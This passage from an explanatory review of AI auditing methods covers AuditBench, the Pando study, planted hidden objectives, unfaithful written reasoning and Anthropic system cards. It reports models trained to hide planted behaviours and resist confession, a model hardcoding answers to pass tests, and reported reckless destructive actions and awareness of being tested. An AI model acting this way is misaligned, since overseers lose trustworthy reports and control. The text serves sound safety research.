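| Answers with activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only by questioning the audited model. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. In two thirds of the audits where the agent could request plain-text continuations, it never did.

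The researchers also tested five tools that use the model's internals: honesty steering, a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations into words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). In models that had learned from documents, with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference in models with the same training against confession that had learned from conversations. In models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points.

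Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case. Through ordinary conversation, the auditing agent found one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. With an autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the scepticism in 8 of 16. Activation oracles raised the total to 14, and two of the questioning tools reached 15.

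The agent could also overlook useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Kaur and colleagues observed a similar failure in data scientists who saw a spike in an age curve and explained it away.

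These success rates may be too optimistic for a real audit, in which nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. An auditor also gets ten guesses and can succeed even if nine are wrong.

### When a model misdescribes its own rule

A tool that examines a model's internals may appear useful only because the auditor did not ask the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this by choosing what kind of explanation, if any, each model learned to give for its decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to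 explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

An AI agent saw ten decisions by each model, inferred a rule and predicted other decisions. Let $D$ be the ten decisions with their inputs, $V$ any explanation the model gives, $W$ the output of an internal tool, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

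$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the decision to someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. If the explanations already determine the decision, $I$ is zero and no internal tool can help.

The results broadly followed this pattern. The table gives the agent's average accuracy, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No training in explanation | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
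|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The agent did best by asking the model when the model's explanations were correct, and by using gradients or relevance patching when they were missing or misleading. Relevance patching is related to the method behind the horse heatmaps. Autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help.

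To find the reason, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each tool gave to the ten facts. Scores from the two gradient-based methods separated the facts that the rule used from those it ignored, with an AUC above 0.79. Scores from autoencoder features had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing. Autoencoder features can show that the model has registered a car's colour, but an auditor needs to know whether the colour affects the decision.

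The advantage of the gradient-based methods is modest. A simple program that used only the ten decisions, but assumed the rule was a decision tree, scored 78.5% on the models with misleading explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. Relevance patching was much better at identifying which facts mattered than at helping the agent predict decisions, because prediction also required the exact thresholds. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model uses a patient's race could therefore find it more useful than these accuracies suggest.

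### Comparing a new model with familiar ones

Many features of a language model are ordinary, such as those for grammar or politeness, and an unwanted one is easy to miss among them. Wu and Che's method subtracts what a new model has in common with others. They first train a shared library of features on four existing models. For a new model with activations $h_\star$, they fit only a matrix $D_\star$ that reconstructs as much as possible from the shared features $z_A$. The remainder is

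$$r_\star = h_\star - D_\star z_A,$$

and they train a small sparse autoencoder on this remainder alone.

To test the method, the researchers planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen. Depending on the objective, the models promoted a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defended Ptolemy's astronomy or brought up the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

In all six runs, three on each model, the planted objective was the top-ranked feature in the remainder. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with one that compares two models. When Wu and Che suppressed the six highest-ranked directions, the models stopped pursuing the objectives entirely, and their answers to unrelated control prompts still showed no sign of the objectives.

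These results are good evidence that the method can locate a known behaviour inside a model, but weaker evidence that it would discover an unknown one. Wu and Che trained each small autoencoder on answers in which the objective was visible, and ranked features by how much more active they were in those answers than in the controls. An auditor who already had a few hundred answers promoting Lunaria Mousse could notice the objective by reading them, without an autoencoder.

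The method also found a pattern that nobody had planted. Compared with the four reference models, Qwen had distinctive features for emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and arguments that put law and order above individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced Qwen's refusal rate on political prompts from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Wu and Che stress that the finding depends on their choice of reference models. If those models had shared the pattern, the library would have included it, so it would not have appeared in the remainder.

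### How researchers made the test models

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately added faults to the models, usually by training a finished model a little further. Szablewski and colleagues tested whether faults added this way are unusually easy to find. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted them so that the models showed the quirk about equally often.

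The internal tools gave very different results from one training method to another, and the methods ranked differently depending on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. One method added the quirk to the data for a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an accidental fault would arise. Activation oracles and steering usually had their lowest or second-lowest scores on these models. Quirks were also harder to identify in models that had learned them from another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

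The tools did best when they could compare the model with a version from before it had the quirk. Developers often have earlier versions of their own models, but those may already contain an accidental fault.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the extra training can damage a test model in other ways. The Pando models they re-examined had lost about 14% of the original model's score for conversation. When they retrained 80 of these models with DPO, the logit lens tended to improve most on those that regained the most general ability. In their own medical models, the relationship depended on the bias. A similar tool recovered more about the bias from race-biased models with higher medical accuracy, but less from gender-biased models that were better at conversation. These are correlations, so developers cannot use them to correct the results of an audit.

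### Written reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives developers a local explanation of each answer with almost no extra work, and they can look for a global pattern by reading the reasoning across many answers. But the written reasoning may omit or misstate what determined the answer.

Wang and colleagues analyzed audits of 163 of their medical models, which they had trained only to choose biased answers, without supervising the reasoning. They counted how often each model's reasoning explicitly relied on the patient's sex, age or race when it gave the biased answer. This rate had a correlation of 0.79 with how well an AI auditor identified the bias by questioning alone, so questioning worked mainly on models whose reasoning made the bias explicit.

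Internal tools did not reliably make up for this. All three that the researchers tried (honesty steering, autoencoder features and a method related to the logit lens) helped the auditor with racial bias, which was already the easiest to find. For age bias, which was the hardest to find, honesty steering lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

In the Pando tests, the agent that read misleading explanations put the wrong facts into its rules more often than expected by chance.

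### What Anthropic reports at release

Anthropic publishes system cards, which are reports on the tests it ran before deploying a model. The card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware during these actions that they are transgressive.

This would help developers decide how to fix a model, since one that does not recognise a limit needs different training from one that recognises it and proceeds anyway. But "aware" is a strong word for a pattern in activations. The pattern could be present without affecting the model's behaviour, so developers would have to change the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes.

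Developers also use internal evidence to judge whether their other tests are valid. If a model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The Mythos 5 card adds that models do not always say when they are aware of being tested, so counting mentions would underestimate this awareness.

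*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar criticism of an earlier card. The post argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of tests. It also objects that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

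Model behaviour prompted the clearest recent change in Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) noted that the company had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk, and reported no new concerning properties in Opus 5. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low" because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

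All of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also cites external testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as consistent with Anthropic's assessment. This provides some outside support, although Anthropic also wrote the summary of METR's findings.

### Standards for an audit

Outsiders would find it easier to judge such claims if auditors followed common standards. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform on which researchers would post replications, criticisms and failed results, and gradually turn them into guidelines. The platform is only a proposal, but the paper already lists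 some basic checks:

- Try the explanation on new and deliberately altered inputs.
- Test it on random or complete samples of the data, and report the failures.
- Run the method on a random or scrambled model, where it should find nothing.
- Change the part of the model that supposedly causes the behaviour, and see whether the behaviour changes.

The experiments with planted faults suggest that auditors should also report what they could find by only questioning the model, so that readers can see what the internal tools added. Auditors should measure their success on test models made in several ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and include some models without a planted fault.

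Those success rates determine how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a certain kind of hidden behaviour, and that their auditors never raise false alarms. Averaged over all the tools, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour to

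$$\frac{0.1\times0.487}{0.1\times0.487+0.9}\approx 5\%.$$

The agent succeeded in 22.2% of audits on the hardest group, and at that rate the chance falls only to 8%. Developers do not know which group their own model resembles more.
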